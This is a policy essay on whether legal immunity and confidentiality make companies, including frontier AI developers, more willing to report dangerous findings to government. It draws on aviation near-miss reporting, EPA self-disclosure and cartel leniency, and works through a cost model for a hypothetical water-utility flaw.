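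The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a law about AI incidents. It can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers were writing to each other at the time, which makes it well suited to finding misleading statements, including half-truths that leave out something important. It would have a much harder case if the company had made no public claim on the subject, for instance if the developer in the water-utility example had never mentioned its model's hacking ability.

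Subpoenas, unlike either index, can uncover the drafts, test records and messages that would help prove motive. But the FTC normally keeps such documents confidential while it investigates, so the public might learn of an omission only if the agency sues or announces a settlement. Some companies may also write less down once they see that an enforcement agency can obtain their internal records.

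## Do protected channels make companies more willing to report?

Legal protection probably does bring in more reports, at least in fields where people who stay silent run a real risk of getting caught. There is very little direct evidence about AI developers. The claim that protection would help is an argument with four steps:

1. Developers keep some worrying findings to themselves because reporting is costly.
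2. Legal protection lowers that cost.
3. When reporting costs less, developers report more of their worrying findings.
4. Governments that receive more of these reports make better decisions and prevent more harm.

Kolt and colleagues list four things that may deter a developer from reporting: rivals could exploit its secrets, its reputation could suffer, plaintiffs could use the report, and competitors that stay silent would avoid all of these problems. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. These motives are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each one matters.

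The second step is only partly true. A channel that offers immunity without secrecy doesn't protect a developer from its rivals, and one that offers secrecy without immunity doesn't protect it from penalties, so much of the risk of reporting remains.

The last two steps need evidence, and most of it comes from aviation, pollution and price fixing.

### Immunity for near collisions

By 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been asking pilots to report near collisions for almost a decade. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular to pilots and controllers, said that many kept quiet because they feared punishment, and that those who did report often left out useful details. The agency promised that for one year it would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if an investigation found a violation. It would also keep a report from the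 public if the person who filed it asked in writing.

FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise to the end of 1971. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the promise had ended. The agency still wanted reports and said its response would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature".

The FAA granted immunity under one reporting scheme and then withdrew it, which is close to an experiment, but the results are poorly documented. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) relies on an industry witness who told Congress that reports fell dramatically after the immunity ended, until the FAA abandoned the scheme. It gives no figures for the fall, and it says the immunity ended after about a year, when the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four. The witness was also arguing for immunity in another scheme at the time. This is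 weak evidence that protection makes a difference. If the account is right, a friendly statement of intent encouraged much less reporting than a guarantee had.

### The move to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but other airlines never heard about it, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, adds that the airline had reported the incident and the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. In this case the company was willing to report, but the warning still didn't reach other airlines.

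In 1975 the FAA started a broader reporting programme with a limited waiver of penalties, but few people used it. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others in aviation were uneasy about confiding in the agency that could punish them. In April 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports and began removing names before the FAA could see them. Reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun.

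Eisenbraun presents the jump in reports as support for immunity, but the FAA's programme had already offered a waiver. The main change was that an independent body read the reports and kept the reporters anonymous, so the jump is better evidence for independence and anonymity. Pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new scheme to their members, which may explain part of the increase.

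In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver while keeping reporters anonymous. He said that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. One airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined the blocked cases replied that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of them only because it had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

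Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, instead of everyone involved, and people with a recent violation lost it. Reporting still grew from about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* gives a figure of 32,000 a year by 1997.

This suggests that very broad immunity wasn't essential. But air traffic also grew, and the new rule gave each crew member a reason to file separately, so one incident could now produce several reports. Reynard, who directed the NASA system, thought a similar scheme could conceivably work without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise that the FAA would never use the report itself against the person who sent it.

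### More reports and fewer accidents

Some of the reports were useful. In its first three months, the NASA system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of the alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Eisenbraun describes a case in which controllers near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a dark night. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

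It is much harder to show that reporting reduced accidents overall. Bond said the FAA's regional directors all believed they had learned nothing significant from the NASA system. The directors had a reason to play down a rival source of information, but the system's supporters cited examples of repairs rather than a fall in the accident rate.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Moore (1987) notes in *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress, that the FAA found no statistical correlation between reports of near midair collisions and actual collisions. Such reports were rising in 1985, but that year's 24 collisions were the second-lowest total in 20 years. Recorded cases of aircraft flying too close together later rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA had introduced reporting without punishment, but some sites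 had also begun to report automatically, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from either change.

### From pilots to companies

The best evidence from aviation is about individuals rather than companies. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a fine or a suspended licence, and the FAA can remove that risk simply by promising not to impose these penalties. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on the aircraft.

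Reporting can hurt an AI company in more ways. It could delay a product, alarm investors or help a rival, and no regulator can waive those consequences. The people who know about the problem may not be the ones who decide whether to report it. The engineers who found the water-utility flaw might want to tell the government at once, while managers and lawyers want to wait. Research on companies that confess to pollution and price fixing is therefore more relevant, though those companies broke the law, whereas an AI developer with a dangerous test result may have done nothing wrong.

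### Companies that confess to pollution

Since the mid-1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. If a company meets every condition, the agency waives the punitive part of the fine but can still take back what the company saved by breaking the rule. This is close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommended, because a polluter can't profit from breaking the law and then confessing.

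*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had immunity from prosecution for violations they reported themselves, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. This supports the third step of the argument, but suggests that protection works alongside the threat of detection. In the R, q and F model, immunity lowers R, what a company loses by reporting, while recent enforcement raises the company's estimate of q, the chance that someone finds the problem anyway.

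In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that those facilities went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. This is some of the best evidence that a company's disclosure can lead to less harm. But facilities chose whether to disclose, and a manager who had already decided to clean up might have done so without the policy.

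In another study, published in 2010, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Facilities with poor records were less likely to keep those promises, so a protected channel might work worst for companies with poor records, which most need it.

Companies may also use a protected channel mainly to report minor problems. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-audit policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and many involved paperwork. An AI agency could likewise receive many reports about late documents and few about failed safeguards.

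### Leniency for cartels

In August 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess, as long as no investigation had begun. The department had offered leniency since 1978, but at its own discretion, and had received about one application a year. Under the new policy it received more than one a month.

Miller (2009) tested the effect of leniency in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using about 20 years of the department's cases. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred their number from the pattern of discoveries. Suppose 100 cartels exist and the authorities catch 10 a year. If leniency raises the detection rate by about 60%, they catch 16 in the first year. If companies then become afraid to form cartels and only 40 remain, they catch about six a year. If leniency works,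 discoveries should jump and then fall below their old level, which is roughly what happened.

In Miller's model, detection rises by 62% and the formation of new cartels falls by 59%. Of the studies described here, this one most strongly links protection to less harm. However, the figures depend on the model, and other changes in enforcement could have contributed to these shifts.

Leniency for cartels works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. Only the first to confess gets full immunity, and the others face prosecution with a cooperative witness against them. An AI developer that privately discovers a dangerous capability has no accomplice who might report it first. The nearest equivalent is an employee or outside tester who might disclose the discovery. Even with leniency, customers who paid a cartel's inflated prices can still sue a company that confesses.

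### What is known about AI developers

None of this shows how an AI developer would react to protection. Neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act has a use restriction, so nobody can yet compare what developers report with and without one.

The closest thing to a trial of protected channels is the sharing agreement among Frontier Model Forum members, which restricts how they may use the information they receive. But the Forum has not published how many findings its members shared, how serious they were, or how many they would have shared without the agreement. The agreement also covers what companies tell competitors, not what they tell regulators.

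Developers have sometimes reported bad news to governments without special protection, as with the visa applications and the weaknesses in cryptography, so not every report requires immunity. But the State Department could have discovered the applications itself, and the cryptography findings embarrassed neither company. These cases don't show whether a company would report a failed safeguard that only its staff knew about.

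A government could learn more by adding a two-year restriction on how reports can be used, then comparing the number and seriousness of reports before and after it took effect. The results would still be uncertain, because there are so few frontier developers that a policy change at one could look like an effect of the law.

### Proposed channels for AI

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a channel that could start as a voluntary scheme. It would limit what each reader sees and hide companies' names from competitors. Developers would also commit in advance to taking part, possibly by paying a deposit. For example, each company might pay in $50 million and get $10 million back for every year it took part in good faith. This addresses the fear of being the only company to report, because competitors would have money at stake too. Good faith would be hard to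 judge, however, because the organisers can't easily tell a company that found nothing from one that didn't report what it found.

If governments later made reporting compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would add safe harbours from liability, penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting, and independent auditors to help catch it. The combination makes sense in the R, q and F model because it reduces what a company stands to lose by reporting honestly and increases the risk of staying silent. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats provided only the liability protection.

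The early-warning system from the water-utility scenario focuses on what happens after a report arrives. A government coordinator would receive findings from developers and independent researchers, then pass the important ones to groups of agencies. Each group would have a named leader responsible for acting on one type of risk, and everyone would use the same terms for urgency. This is a sensible response to failures like the one in 1974, when the FAA had a warning but didn't know what to do with it, though it would do less to persuade a reluctant company to report a finding.

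Only Congress could protect developers throughout the United States. If California promised not to use a report against a company, the Federal Trade Commission could still use it.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public in October 2026. According to The Next Web, it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would then have less to fear from submitting an alarming report, but officials would have fewer ways to act on it. A flaw in water-utility software, for example, might be serious without being an imminent catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

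### One finding under three designs

The invented developer's water-utility finding shows how much a channel's details matter. The table splits R into its parts, in millions of dollars. As in the earlier example, a hidden finding costs the company $200 million (F) if it comes out.

| Cost of reporting | Public report | Secret, no immunity | Secret, with a use restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and extra safeguards | 10 | 10 | 10 |
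| Investigation and penalties | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Lawsuits that quote the report | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reactions of rivals and customers | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Total (R) | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Reporting pays if q is above | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |

Secrecy lowers the cost of reporting by $20 million, and restricting how the government can use the report lowers it by another $15 million. But if the chance of exposure is 10%, silence costs $20 million on average, which is still less than reporting with both protections, so the company stays silent under all three designs.

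The government could change this in two ways. It could bar courts from admitting the report as evidence, which would cut R to $15 million under the protected design. Or it could make exposure more likely. If audits raised q to 15%, silence would cost $30 million, and the company would report under the protected design but not under the others. At 25%, it would report under either secret design. Protection therefore reduces how much outside scrutiny a government needs, but some is still necessary.

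The harm from delay is the same in each column because a use restriction shouldn't stop officials from warning utilities, getting the software fixed, or perhaps asking the developer to wait before releasing the model.

Even if the developer were willing to report this flaw publicly, it should do so only after the repair, as with other software flaws.

### Objections to protection

Protected channels can shelter negligence. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, using a programme that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and fix it. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying the aircraft for another eight days, on 1,451 passenger flights. Several of the aircraft turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

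A well-written rule can prevent some of this. Protection could end if the company didn't stop the dangerous activity at once, and it could exclude deliberate violations and repeat offenders, as the aviation and pollution schemes do. It could also cover only the report, leaving investigators free to use the company's ordinary records. A developer that ignored three internal warnings before an attack should not be able to keep investigators from using those warnings by attaching them to a report.

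In the Southwest case, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA office responsible for the airline had developed an overly collaborative relationship with it. An inspector who depends on voluntary disclosures has a reason not to upset the people who make them. NASA avoided this problem because it received reports without having the power to punish anyone. But an independent recipient also can't order repairs, so it needs a reliable way to pass on warnings about urgent dangers.

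Secrecy can deprive outside researchers of information that they sometimes use to catch government mistakes. After most US air traffic controllers lost their jobs in a 1981 strike, the FAA cited falling numbers of near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports under freedom-of-information law and found that many were missing from the FAA's database. Moore recounts that the agency then raised its 1984 total from 299 to 589. The group could not have checked the count if those reports had been exempt from disclosure, as AI developers' incident reports to California are.

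Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, where many of the most useful questions came from people outside government. Whoever runs a protected channel could publish its findings without names or dangerous details, as NASA does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supports legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models, which more than 350 researchers and advocates endorsed in a 2024 letter. Independent testing would produce evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's willingness to report.

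Receiving too many trivial reports is less of a worry for AI than for banking, because only a few companies train frontier models. NASA's staff also found that reports that seemed trivial on their own could reveal a serious problem when read together. Still, a developer could hide one alarming result among 400 harmless ones, so the agency would need experts to read the reports and a rule requiring developers to put the most serious findings first.

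The Frontier Model Forum warns of a different problem, that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by tying the duty to the finding, so that a company would have to give the government the same report whether or not it had told its competitors. A company might still prefer not to hear a competitor's warning if learning about a flaw obliged it to check its own models and report what it found. A rule that protected companies for a short time while they checked would make it safer for them to hear such warnings.
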